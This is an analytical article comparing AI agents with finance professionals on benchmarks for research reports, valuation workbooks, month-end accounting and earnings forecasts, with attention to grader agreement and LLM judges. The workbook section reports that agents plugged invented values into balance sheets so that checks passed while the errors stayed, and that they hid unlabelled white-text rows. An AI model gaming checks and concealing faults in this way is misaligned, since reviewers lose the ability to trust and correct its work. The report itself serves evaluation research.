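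*DeepFinance* (November 2026), the latest study of long assignments, tested 22 model configurations on 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. For each task, the agent receives a request and about 19 files. It must choose between conflicting sources and document its work so that a reviewer can follow it. Experts wrote an average of 84 grading criteria per task, covering the finished work, the steps taken and the judgement shown.

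GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, although the top four configurations were too close to separate statistically. In FinProBench, professionals' documents lost about 26 points out of 100 on rubrics drawn from their colleagues' work, so the 42.4% of criteria that GPT-6 Astra missed does not measure how far it falls short of professionals.

A bank can learn more from how the models failed than from the score. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, which a reviewer can catch by tracing each figure to its source. They also found evidence that should have changed the decision but did not act on it. A reviewer who checks only the figures would miss the second failure, because they could all be correct.

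## How much experts agree when they grade financial analysis

Finance experts often disagree widely when they score the same report. The most direct measurement comes from *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial research agents published in June, in which two experts' scores for the same report differed by 15.36 points out of 100 on average. In FinProBench, professionals led the best agent by 3.4 points out of 100. Language models graded that work, but a panel of finance experts would not necessarily have settled whether the professionals' work was better. A gap of a few points in subjective quality means little unless it is based on many reports and several graders.

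### Checkable questions and research reports

The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China led the work on ICBCBench, with more than 50 experts from over 40 organisations, including banks, brokers and asset managers. The public version has 80 questions with checkable answers and 40 assignments to write research reports. Half of each set is in English and half in Chinese. Another 60 tasks are kept private so that developers cannot train their systems on them.

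One question with a checkable answer asks which exchange operator announced a deal for the fund platform Allfunds in January 2026, and what value of assets Allfunds administered in September 2025. The answers are Deutsche Börse and €1.7 trillion. To make these questions hard, Li and colleagues tested each draft on three language models. If more than one model solved it, the question's writer had to make it harder.

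A typical report assignment is to review how banks use data and automation to win and keep customers, judge how well this works and propose improvements. Experts drafted a rubric for each assignment, GPT-5.4 refined it and at least three more experts reviewed it. The score for a report is

S = 0.8 × E + 0.1 × C + 0.1 × Q,

where E is the rubric score, C is the percentage of cited statements that the linked page supports, and Q measures how authoritative and recent the sources are. Each runs from 0 to 100. The paper calls E the expert score, but an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, awards it.

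OpenAI's o3 deep research had the highest score for English reports:

0.8 × 78.55 + 0.1 × 74.47 + 0.1 × 15.49 = 71.84.

Nine of those points come from citations and sources. The paper lists no score in either category for 16 of the 19 systems. Their totals equal 80% of their rubric scores, so they apparently received zero for both. It is unclear whether their reports lacked usable links or nobody checked them. On the rubric alone, o3 deep research ranks seventh, 3.7 points behind the leader.

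ICBCBench does not rank any human-written reports, so it cannot show whether agents write better or worse reports than analysts. It also measures how much experts agree, which is the part relevant here.

### Two experts, one report

For the agreement study, Li and colleagues gave reports by five agents to more than 30 financial experts, most of them analysts or researchers with over three years' experience. Each expert scored the reports on up to five questions in their own field. The team then compared the experts' scores and rankings of the reports.

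The invented scores below show how the two comparisons work.

| Report | Expert A | Expert B | Difference | A's rank | B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 65 | 62 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The average difference is 75/5 = 15 points. Rank correlation ignores the scores and uses only the order. For n reports without ties, it is

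1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The ranks differ by two places for reports 2 and 4, so the squared differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the experts put the reports in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The real experts had an average difference of 15.36 points and a rank correlation of 0.638, so the two in this example are fairly typical. They also agree on which report is better in seven of the ten possible pairs, compared with 71.1% for the real experts.

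Some of this disagreement comes from one expert being stricter than the other. Expert B's marks are 15 points lower than A's on average. Adding 15 points to each of B's marks would cut the average absolute difference to 6 points but leave the correlation at 0.6. A strict grader doesn't change the gap between professionals and agents if the same experts grade both sets of reports, because both sets lose the same number of points. If different experts grade each set, a difference in strictness can be mistaken for a difference in quality.

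The rubrics allow experts to give the same report different scores. In the published example for the banking assignment, a report that is largely complete but lacks detail earns 6 to 8 points on a ten-point criterion. Two experts could both place a report in that band on every criterion and still give it totals of 60 and 80.

The published figures probably understate how much experts disagree. Before calculating them, Li and colleagues removed the samples on which experts agreed least, reasoning that inconsistent human scores would unfairly penalise the LLM judges. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which turns negative when experts differ so much about the same reports that their scores no longer separate one report from another. This left 36 samples from 25 experts, covering 15 of the 60 questions.

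The researchers do not report how many samples they removed for disagreement, and some questions may have dropped out because too few experts chose them. But removing samples for disagreement could have raised the reported agreement substantially. If the researchers discarded 15 questions on which the experts' rankings were unrelated, the average correlation across all 30 would be about 0.32.

### How many reports a small gap needs

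The published figure gives a rough estimate of how precisely experts could measure the gap between a professional's scores and an agent's. If the differences between two experts' grades follow a normal distribution centred on zero, an average absolute difference of 15.36 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 points. Suppose one expert grades the professional's report on each task and another grades the agent's. Over n tasks, disagreement between graders alone would give the average gap a standard error of about 19/√n points.

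With FinProBench's 20 tasks, the standard error from grading is about 4.3 points, so a gap would have to reach nearly 9 points to stand out from grading error. The study would need about 130 tasks for a gap of 3.4 points to be twice its standard error, and more in practice, because professionals and agents also do better on some tasks than on others.

Using three independent graders for each report would cut the 130 to a little over 40. Having the same experts grade both sides would reduce the number further. More graders would not remove a preference that experts share, such as one for familiar formats.

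### An LLM judge among the experts

The LLM judges' scores differed from the experts' by 12.20 points on average, less than the experts' scores differed from one another. Li and colleagues also found that different LLM judges' scores were only 5.83 points apart, which they call "super-human scoring stability". Stability is useful for getting repeatable results, but stable scores can still be inaccurate.

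The 12.20 figure is less impressive than it looks. A judge that always gave the average of many experts' scores would differ from any single expert by about 15.36/√2 ≈ 10.9 points, because only the single expert's score would contain individual error. A judge can also get a small average difference by giving everything middling marks. In the example above, a judge that gave all five reports 62.5 would differ from Expert A by 8.5 points and from Expert B by 9.7 on average, even though its scores would not separate the best report from the worst.

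Rank correlation reveals a judge of that kind. The LLM judges' rank correlation with the experts was 0.643, about what another expert would have achieved. This is reasonable support for using them to rank agents, but weaker support for using them to compare agents with people, because the experts and judges graded only agents' reports, and elsewhere an LLM judge overrated models' spreadsheets.

Two other studies found a similar pattern. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, had three analysts with about ten years' experience each decide whether reports met narrow yes-or-no criteria. Two analysts gave the same answer 81.1% of the time. But two people who answered at random would also often agree, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved. Here the published figures imply chance agreement of about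 50%, which gives

(0.811 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.62.

Agreement between models and analysts was slightly higher, at 84.8%, with a kappa of 0.694.

*FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use financial tools, had two people rate final answers from 1 to 5. Their agreement with each other was 0.567, while the LLM judge's agreement with their average rating was 0.720. This comparison favours the judge, because an average of two ratings contains less individual error than one rating. The two figures are also different statistics, so they are not strictly comparable.

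Researchers can raise agreement by keeping only the criteria that graders apply consistently, but this changes what the test measures. Luan and colleagues started with 14,450 criteria written by language models and kept the 25.5% for which three LLM judges gave identical verdicts on all ten reports for the question. In a separate check, a judge's verdicts changed between repeated runs for 10.0% of criteria about insight, compared with 6.9% of those about following instructions. A strict filter is therefore likely to remove a larger share of the criteria about insight.

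### The "illusion of competence"

Li and colleagues argue that proprietary research agents create an "illusion of competence" by writing polished, authoritative reports that hide a poor command of the facts. OpenAI's o3 deep research seems to fit this description, since it scored 71.84 on reports in English but 37.50 on English-language questions with checkable answers. xAI's Grok 3 scored 56.43 on the reports and 10.00 on the questions.

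The score of 37.50 means that o3 deep research answered 15 of 40 questions correctly. The 71.84 is a weighted sum of points for structure, analysis, citations and sources, and nobody has shown that a report with 72 points is as good as a set of answers that is 72% correct. The gap between the scores therefore does not necessarily mean that the reports are misleading. The checkable questions were also selected to be hard for language models, and an answer to a multiple-choice question with several correct options gets no points unless it lists exactly the right ones.

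The difference between o3 deep research's scores for reports and for checkable questions also depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. On the private English tasks, it scored 69.05 for reports and 55.00 for checkable questions, which cuts the difference from 34 points to 14. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored higher on checkable questions (85.00) than on reports (64.83), so by the same reasoning its report score would understate its knowledge.

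Like proprietary systems, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored higher on reports than on checkable questions. Its scores on the public English tasks were 64.81 and 17.50, a larger gap than o3 deep research had. Search and other tools seem to matter more than whether a model is open. GPT-5.5 scored 27.50 on checkable questions by itself and 52.50 in DeerFlow, an open-source framework, while its report score rose by only two points. Much of the apparent weakness on facts may therefore come from poor searching.

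The paper calls the two abilities "fundamentally orthogonal", meaning unrelated, but the caption to its chart of the same scores reports a strong positive correlation. The correlation calculated from the published scores of all 19 systems is about 0.39 in English and 0.34 in Chinese. Both are moderate, and with so few systems neither is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The claim that good writing hides errors from graders could still be true. Researchers could test it by checking the facts in the reports and seeing whether those with more errors still got high grades. A controlled experiment would be better. They could take a set of accurate, well-written reports, change important figures or reverse a conclusion in half of them, and ask experts who had not seen the originals to grade them all. If the altered reports scored as well as the accurate ones, the graders would be missing the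 errors. Repeating the experiment with badly written reports would show whether the good writing was responsible.

The existing evidence that comes closer to this than the two scores do is mixed. In Deep FinResearch Bench, Google's agent wrote the best-graded reports but ranked third of four on how well its citations supported its claims. In ICBCBench, however, the system with the highest score for English reports also had the best-supported citations, at 74.47%.

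### Samaya's investor questions

A low rubric score is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. *FrontierFinance*, by Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues at Samaya (2026), tested agents on 220 investor queries and graded the answers against 11,543 yes-or-no criteria. It is unrelated to the valuation workbooks of the same name by Krumdick and colleagues. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 did best among general models, meeting an average of 49.2% of the criteria per query. No analysts answered the queries, so we don't know whether an experienced one would score 50% or 90%.

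The score also depends on the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 met 33.0% of the criteria with web search alone and 45.0% with a set of financial tools. Samaya's own system came first with 56.0%, but the company reported 50.8% in its blog post about the benchmark, only 1.6 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. Samaya sells an agent platform to investors, and its staff wrote the queries and criteria, so its system may suit their idea of a good answer.

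Of the criteria, 74.0% test whether an answer extracts particular facts, and only 4.8% test analysis and interpretation. One query is about which medical technology companies would gain or lose under the new US administration in 2025. Its rubric gives credit for stating that Becton Dickinson, a medical device maker, had quarterly sales of $5.27 billion, although sales figures were not requested. An analyst who left the figure out to keep the answer short would lose that credit.

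Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts could give different but equally valid answers to an open-ended query. If each analyst listed ten companies and six appeared on both lists, an analyst graded against the other's list would score 60% without making a mistake. No system scored above 37% on queries that ask for companies matching some description, and it is impossible to tell how much of the shortfall is error.

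The researchers reply that such effects average out over many queries. This is true of random differences, but not if the rubrics consistently require more detail than a client would want or reflect the habits of one group of analysts. There are also only 17 queries of this type.

theagenticanalyst, the competitor who had criticised BigFinanceBench's answer key, read all 220 rubrics and found faults in 163, including all 17 of these. One query asks for the top ten listed quantum computing companies without defining "top", and its rubric requires a particular list that leaves out IonQ, a well-known company in the field. In another, 191 of 199 criteria reproduce one analyst's debt model of Norwegian Cruise Line, including its arbitrary assumptions.

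He then had two language models review 73 rubrics that he considered faulty and 20 that he considered sound, without telling them which were which. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73 and in five of the 20. This supports his view that many rubrics have faults, but the models differed on how serious they were. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 54 of the 73 would make a correct answer fail, while Claude Opus 5 put the number at 29.

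He also points out that systems scored worse in the categories with more faulty rubrics. But those categories contain the most open-ended work, so harder tasks could produce the same pattern.

Experts tend to approve of individual criteria that others have written. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, experts who had not written the tasks judged 93.9% of the criteria to be justified. But it is much easier to agree that a criterion is reasonable than to choose the same one independently. Lee and colleagues scored the same answers to 48 of the Samaya queries twice, once with the original rubrics and once with rubrics written by their own system, and the scores differed by 22.2 points on average. That is more than the average difference between two experts in ICBCBench, although the tests are too different for an exact comparison.

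Three analysts compared the generated rubrics with the experts' rubrics without knowing which was which, and rarely preferred the experts' version for the Samaya queries. However, the analysts worked for the company that developed the generated rubrics, and they compared only 15 pairs from this benchmark.

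## Valuation models and month-end accounts

Two 2026 studies of spreadsheet work reached opposite results on whether professionals outperform language models. In FrontierFinance, published in April by Krumdick and colleagues at Kensho and S&P Global, finance professionals averaged 77.2% on ten valuation and deal workbooks, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.8%. In October, the data company Mercor reported that 12 licensed accountants averaged about 37% on four month-end tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*).

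Differences in the tasks and scoring explain the opposite results better than the models' ages do. Claude Opus 5 is newer than the models in FrontierFinance, but models older than GPT-5.4 also beat the accountants.

### A buyout workbook

One FrontierFinance task concerns a leveraged buyout, in which a private equity fund borrows part of the price of a company and repays the debt from the company's cash flow. The fund is considering a bid for the video game company Electronic Arts at $210 a share. There are 260 million shares, so the bid would value the equity at $54.6 billion. The fund would borrow $12 billion through one loan and $6 billion through a second, more expensive one.

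The participant must collect the company's past results from its US filings, forecast the next five years, calculate how quickly the company can repay the debt and work out the fund's yearly return. The participant then prepares a slide presentation recommending whether to bid. The instructions fix the deal terms but leave most of the forecast to the participant's judgement and require a written reason for each assumption.

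The interest calculation is awkward because it runs in a circle. Interest depends on the average debt during the year, which depends on how much the company repays, which depends on how much cash is left after interest. Suppose the company has $1,500 million in the first year to cover both interest and repayments on the $12 billion loan, and ignore tax. The loan costs 8.2% a year, made up of a base rate of 3.7% and a margin of 4.5%. If I is the interest in millions of dollars, the year-end balance is 12,000 − (1,500 − I), so

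I = 0.082 × (12,000 + 10,500 + I) / 2,

which gives I ≈ 962. A spreadsheet can solve this by repeating the calculation until the figures settle. If the base rate rises by one percentage point, the interest should rise to about $1,085 million. A workbook in which someone has typed 962 as a fixed number would still show $962 million, and every later figure that depends on it would be wrong.

### Marking by the cost of repair

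A finance professional wrote a detailed rubric for each kind of workbook, and Krumdick and colleagues set the points so that mistakes that take a person longer to fix lose more points. In the buyout rubric, interest that follows from the debt calculation earns 30 points if a working switch at the top of the sheet can turn the circular calculation off, and 15 points without such a switch. Interest entered as a fixed number earns 5.

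The rubric gives much less weight to the quality of the forecast. Historical figures that exactly match the filings earn 50 points, while a well-reasoned revenue forecast earns at most 15. Even a flat growth rate with no stated reason earns five. This weighting makes sense for measuring how much repair a workbook needs, since a growth rate takes seconds to change when the formulas are sound, but it makes the score a weak measure of investment judgement.

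Before awarding any points, graders check whether the workbook uses the right filings and financial year. Under the buyout rubric, a workbook that fails this check automatically scores zero. The published results have a colour for workbooks that failed, but the lowest of the 30 scores is 35.3%, so the graders seem to have awarded points anyway. Applying the rule strictly would lower the average of any side that had failures.

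### The scores on ten workbooks

| Task | Kind of workbook | Professionals | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Professionals' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Splunk | Merger | 77.5 | 69.9 | 72.9 | 20 |
| Johnson & Johnson and Shockwave | Merger | 73.0 | 80.6 | 75.6 | 17 |
| Merck | Linked financial statements | 67.6 | 73.8 | 36.5 | 35 |
| Rackspace | Linked financial statements | 77.4 | 49.2 | 67.6 | 35 |
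| Electronic Arts | Buyout | 72.2 | 77.1 | 76.1 | 19 |
| Walgreens | Buyout | 74.4 | 61.6 | 35.3 | 21 |
| Carnival | Lending | 79.8 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 7.5 |
| MGM | Lending | 76.0 | 71.6 | 62.5 | 6.5 |
| AutoZone | Discounted cash flow | 88.6 | 78.7 | 58.7 | 11 |
| Thor | Discounted cash flow | 85.0 | 70.5 | 61.1 | 11 |
| Average | | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 18.3 |

The professionals scored higher than GPT-5.4 on seven of the ten tasks, though not on Electronic Arts. Their average lead was 6.3 points, but the difference varied widely between tasks, so the lead has a standard error of about 3.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 14 points. The study therefore doesn't establish that professionals do better than GPT-5.4 on such work in general. Rackspace contributes 45% of the lead, which falls to 3.8 points without it. The professionals' lead over Opus 4.6 was 15.4 points, with a standard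 error of 4.7, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The human baseline comes from fairly junior professionals, who had two to five years' experience, including two to three years of building such workbooks, and volunteered without pay. They could not use their usual plug-ins, because the agents had none. More senior analysts might have scored much higher, as they did in the July 2026 tests by Lu and colleagues.

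A finance expert graded the professionals' workbooks, while trained data annotators graded the agents' under a finance analyst's supervision. The annotators had finance degrees but little experience of building workbooks from scratch. Their scores correlated with the lead expert's at 0.965, but they could still have been stricter than the expert. Marking every workbook five points lower would not change the correlation, but it would account for most of the 6.3-point gap. The graders also knew, or could easily have guessed, whether a professional or an agent had produced each workbook.

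### Faults in the agents' and the professionals' workbooks

The agents were good at finding information in filings and explaining it, but worse at turning it into a workbook that someone else could check and update. They often typed fixed numbers where they should have used formulas. Some formulas combined unrelated quantities or linked a forecast to the wrong year. Neither agent correctly handled circular calculations, such as the interest on the buyout loan.

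Some agents also hid problems in their work. On a balance sheet, assets must equal liabilities plus the owners' equity. When they don't in a forecast, an analyst looks for the mistake that caused the difference. The agents sometimes inserted an implausible, invented value to close the difference, so the built-in check passed but the mistake stayed in the workbook. In another case, an agent built about 88 hidden, unlabelled rows in white text to do what one standard spreadsheet function would have done.

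The professionals' workbooks were well organised and their formulas mostly worked. The main weakness was forecasting. The professionals sometimes assumed a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales, or averaged a few recent years although the figures showed a clear trend, and they did not always give a reason.

This is almost the opposite of the common view that models can do the mechanical work while people supply the judgement. Deep FinResearch Bench found a similar pattern in written reports, where the professionals' largest lead over Google's agent was on coherence and they scored slightly below it on the quality of assumptions. But neither study shows that agents forecast better. The faults in the professionals' forecasts may have stood out because their workbooks had few other faults.

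### The time saved after review and rebuilding

GPT-5.4 took an average of 0.97 hours per workbook and Opus 4.6 took 0.71, compared with 18.3 hours for the professionals. GPT-5.4 cost about $15 per task. But a bank can't use a draft until someone has checked it and repaired or rebuilt it. The graders judged that rebuilding would have been quicker than revising for one of the professionals' workbooks, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's.

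A rough calculation shows how much time a bank could save. Suppose an analyst reviews every draft for 2.5 hours, about as long as the graders needed. With probability p the draft is unusable and the analyst builds a new workbook in 18.3 hours. Otherwise the analyst repairs the draft in r hours. Using the agent saves time if

2.5 + 18.3p + r(1 − p) < 18.3, which means r < 18.3 − 2.5/(1 − p).

To save time, repairs must take less than about 15 hours with GPT-5.4 (p = 0.2) and less than about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 (p = 0.6). If repairing a usable draft took five hours, a workbook would take 10.2 hours on average with GPT-5.4 and 15.5 hours with Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 would then save about 8 hours per workbook, or 44%, and Opus 4.6 would save less than 3 hours. Krumdick and colleagues did not measure repair time, so the real saving is unknown.

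The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Nobody has to watch the agent while it works, so its running time costs nothing.
- The reviewer recognises every unusable draft and finds every fault that needs repair.
- Unusable drafts are as common on short tasks as on long ones.
- An hour of review costs the same as an hour of building, although reviewers are usually more senior.
- The analyst's own workbook needs no review, repair or rebuilding.

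The last assumption biases the comparison against the agents. If the bank would also spend 2.5 hours reviewing any workbook that an analyst builds from scratch, both limits rise by 2.5 hours.

The assumption of 18.3 hours per workbook may be too high, however, which would favour the agents. The finance professional who helped design the tasks expected them to take 12.5 hours on average. Krumdick and colleagues think the participants were slower partly because they had to follow an unfamiliar rubric. The participants also got faster with practice. The lending workbooks, which came after the buyouts and shared much of their logic, took only 6.5 and 7.5 hours. For an analyst who needs 12.5 hours, the limits fall to about 9 hours for GPT-5.4 and 6 for Opus 4.6.

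The rebuild rates are also uncertain because each comes from only ten workbooks. GPT-5.4's two rebuilds out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Even at 56%, GPT-5.4 would save time if repairs took less than about 12.6 hours. With so few workbooks, the difference between one rebuild for the professionals and two for GPT-5.4 is no evidence that the professionals' work is more usable. Only the comparison with Opus 4.6 supports the paper's claim that people are more likely to produce work fit for a client.

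### An LLM judge that marked too generously

Krumdick and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, with the ability to open the workbooks and look up company filings. Without the rubric, it followed a short guide written by someone with no financial expertise, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.204 with the human graders'. With the rubric, the correlation rose to 0.627. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge's scores account for about 4% of the variation in human scores without the rubric and 39% with it.

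Even with the rubric, the judge scored the agents' work too highly. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0% over all 25 tasks, while human graders gave them 70.9% and 61.8% on ten of those tasks. The other 15 tasks may have been easier, but the judge also gave consistently higher scores than the humans to the workbooks that both graded. Comparing the judge's averages for the agents with the professionals' 77.2% would have made both agents appear better than the professionals.

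Raising the correlation does not make a judge less generous. Researchers who use such a judge need to have it and humans score some of the same work, from both people and agents, and then correct its scores for any difference. Krumdick and colleagues also found strong signs that Sonnet 4.6 favoured its own workbooks, which it gave an average of 84.0%, higher than Opus 4.6's.

### Newer models on similar workbooks

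No one appears to have repeated FrontierFinance's human comparison on current models. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests newer models on similar work, including buyouts, mergers and discounted-cash-flow valuations that would take an expert at least five hours. In the version that ran until 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 76.7% and took about half an hour per task. Claude Opus 4.7, which was available in April, scored 63.7%, and its successor Opus 5.5 scored 75.9%.

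A 12-point improvement would put GPT-5.4 ahead of the professionals in FrontierFinance, but the two tests differ too much to assume that the improvement would carry over. Vals AI gives the agents the source files, so they don't have to search company filings, and its test has no human baseline. Half of the Vals AI score comes from a mode without an LLM judge, in which the agent fills in a template and earns credit only for cells that match a reference workbook. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80.8% in that mode.

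In the other mode, where the agent builds the workbook from scratch, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numerical results. A formula can refer to the right cells and still give the wrong result if one of them contains the wrong figure, such as last year's revenue. Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same generation as the agents in FrontierFinance, passed 82% of the formula checks. The FrontierFinance agents may therefore have used fixed numbers so often partly because of the tasks and the simple set-up.

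Long chains of calculations remain difficult for language models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both buyouts and discounted-cash-flow valuations, but 87% on summaries of customer data, where one mistake affects fewer other figures.

### Twelve accountants and four month-end tasks

At the end of each month, a company's accountants close its books. They check that records from different systems agree, add costs that belong to the month but have not yet been invoiced, and prepare the accounts. If a contractor finishes a job in March and sends the bill in April, for example, the cost belongs in March.

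In Mercor's study, licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience worked through four such cases without AI. In each, they searched a company's files for the right figures, did the calculations and produced a table of results. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, while Claude Opus 5 finished every attempt in under ten minutes. The accountants' scores ranged from 0% to about 90% and averaged 37%, 63 points below Claude's.

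The 20 perfect attempts are strong evidence about these four tasks. If the attempts were independent, a model would need to produce perfect results at least 86% of the time to have a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row. But the attempts are weak evidence about month-end work in general, because they cover only four sets of company files.

Barton also reports that each rubric criterion met cost $10.35 with an accountant, about 49 times the $0.21 it cost with Claude Opus 5. Much of that difference comes from the accountants' low scores, because the cost of their time is spread over the few criteria they met. If they had met every criterion in the same time, the cost would have been about $3.83 per criterion (0.37 × $10.35), still about 18 times the model's.

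### Why the accountants scored so low

The tasks are simplified versions of ones designed to make language models fail. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) describe how 42 accounting experts created the original 160 tasks around fictional companies. They planted contradictions in the files and kept a register of these traps. The rubrics cover only the final answer, not the steps that led to it, and each criterion tests one fact, with some tolerance for rounding.

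With this kind of scoring, a single oversight can lose most of the marks. Suppose the answer is a table of ten figures and an unrecorded $4,000 invoice affects seven of them. An accountant who misses the invoice but does everything else correctly scores 30%. A grader who gave credit for correct work based on the wrong total might take off only one point and award 90%. Having several traps in a row makes a miss more likely. An accountant with an 80% chance of spotting each of five traps will spot all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

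The accountants also lacked the context they would have had at work. Someone who has closed a company's books for a year knows which supplier always bills late and which colleague to ask about an odd entry. These accountants had never seen the companies before and had no colleagues to ask. Claude Opus 5 lacked this context too, but that was less of a disadvantage for it, because it could read all the files closely in a few minutes and would not have had an employee's knowledge of the company in normal use either.

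The result is still meaningful, because companies' files do contain contradictions and an accountant who overlooks an invoice can produce a wrong profit figure. But the 37% score doesn't measure how much of an accountant's normal work is correct. The experts who wrote the tasks had expected junior accountants to score about 30% and mid-level ones about 55%. Barton calls the participants junior, but they had more than five years' experience and a licence. Many employers would consider them mid-level, which would make their score lower than expected.

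The simplification probably helped the models too. On the original tasks, Benchek and colleagues found in July that the best of the nine models they tested, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. No model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. They did not test Claude Opus 5, so its perfect record on the simplified tasks does not show how it would do on the originals.

Mercor has a commercial interest in such results. It pays people to help train AI models, rate their output and create the tasks in its tests (Fortune, 2026). Barton argues that tests should move on to work that people cannot do, or can do only at great cost, and notes that some tasks already take many experts tens of hours to build. Such tests would increase demand for what Mercor sells. But this interest does not always favour good results for models. In an earlier Mercor test of banking, consulting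 and legal work, the best agent completed only 24.0% of tasks on its first attempt (TechInformed).

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but Claude Opus 5 got perfect scores, which a person could not improve. Evidence from firms is more useful for that question. MIT Sloan describes a study in which accountants who used AI software closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and recorded transactions in more detail. They moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as communication and quality checks. Firms that adopt such software may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

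### Model date, task structure and scoring

Claude Opus 5's lead over the accountants is as large as it is partly because the model is newer, but an older model, OpenAI's o3, had already passed their average on the same four tasks in spring 2025. GPT-5 scored about 69% on those tasks. Both o3 and GPT-5 are older than GPT-5.4, which trailed the professionals in FrontierFinance. Claude Fable 5, however, was still 12.6 points behind junior analysts on the valuation workbooks that Lu and colleagues tested in July 2026, although the agents had only 30 minutes for each workbook.

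The structure of the tasks probably matters more. The month-end tasks came with the files, had settled answers and produced a table. For the buyout, an agent had to find the filings, choose its own forecast and build a workbook that still worked when someone changed an assumption. The work was also several times longer, so mistakes had more chances to spread.

Results also vary widely within accounting. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) had agents prepare eight kinds of audit document. The agents met a strict standard in 94.5% of attempts to check that a company's list of ledger entries was complete, a task estimated to take a person two to four hours. They met it in only 7.6% of attempts at documents on revenue, which are estimated to take eight to twelve hours. The three kinds of document that take people longest had the three lowest pass rates, all below 17%. A study that tested only one kind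 of document could therefore greatly overstate or understate how well agents do audit work.

Participants also differed in what they knew about the marking. The professionals in FrontierFinance received the rubric with the assignment, so they knew which features the graders would look for. The accountants in Mercor's study had to find hidden traps by themselves. A list of what to check would probably have raised their scores considerably, but Claude Opus 5's score could not have risen any further.

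The scoring rules also favoured the side that came out ahead in each study. FrontierFinance deducted points for hard-coded numbers and poor layout, the agents' typical faults, even when the results were correct. Mercor counted correct final figures, so a model would have lost no points for hard-coding numbers. An accountant who set out the work clearly but missed one invoice could lose most of the points, although a reviewer might correct the mistake in minutes.

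Researchers could measure the effect of scoring by grading the same work twice, once on the final figures and once on the time needed to make it usable. They could start with the 30 workbooks that experts have already graded in FrontierFinance. If GPT-5.4 moved ahead of the professionals when only the final figures counted, the scoring rule would explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. If the professionals stayed ahead, the length and open-endedness of the tasks would be the more likely explanation.

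## Earnings forecasts and stock selection

Forecasts are easier to score than reports or workbooks because they can eventually be compared with what happened. In two tests, language models' forecasts of company earnings were more accurate than analysts' published forecasts. *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024) reported that GPT-4 predicted the direction of earnings correctly 60% of the time, compared with 53% for analysts, but the University of Chicago team has since withdrawn the paper. In a November 2026 test, the start-up Samaya's forecasts were closer to actual earnings than analysts' forecasts for 40 of 50 companies. There is much less evidence that models can pick shares that beat the market.

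### GPT-4 and the direction of earnings

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo two years of a company's balance sheets and three years of its income statements, in a standard layout without names or dates. The model had to predict whether earnings per share would rise or fall in the following year. The full dataset had 150,678 sets of accounts from 1968 to 2021. To compare the model with analysts, the researchers used 39,533 cases since 1983 in which at least three analysts had published a forecast within a month of the company's latest results. They counted a median forecast above the latest earnings as a prediction of a rise.

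When the prompt simply asked for a prediction, GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, about as often as the analysts. A second prompt told it to work as an analyst would:

1. Describe notable changes in the accounts.
2. Choose some financial ratios, state their formulas and calculate them.
3. Explain what the ratios mean for the business.
4. Combine all this into a prediction, with reasons.

The prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy to 60% and accounted for nearly all of its lead over the analysts. A neural network trained for the task did about as well, and one trained on both the accounts and GPT-4's written analysis reached 63%.

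The analysts' 53% is an odd human baseline, because earnings rose in about 55.5% of cases. Predicting a rise every time would have beaten the analysts and come within five points of GPT-4. The analysts' score reflects the measure more than their skill, since their job is to forecast an amount and the measure scores only the direction of change. If a company earned $2.00 a share last year and $1.99 this year, an analyst who forecast $2.01 was only two cents out but counts as wrong, while one who forecast $1.00 counts as right.

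GPT-4 and the analysts also had slightly different targets. Analysts usually forecast adjusted earnings, which leave out some one-off items, but the study checked their predictions against earnings under standard accounting rules. The two measures moved in the same direction in about 90% of cases. Kim and colleagues chose standard earnings because they gave the analysts a slightly higher score than adjusted earnings would have, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain GPT-4's lead. The analysts also had the company's name, its news and knowledge of its industry, which GPT-4 lacked.

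### The withdrawal

The last full draft dates from November 2024. Nikolaev withdrew the paper from a public research archive in February 2025. SUERF, a European forum for finance research, also took down Kim and colleagues' policy brief about the paper at the author's request, pending revision. No revised version appears to be available.

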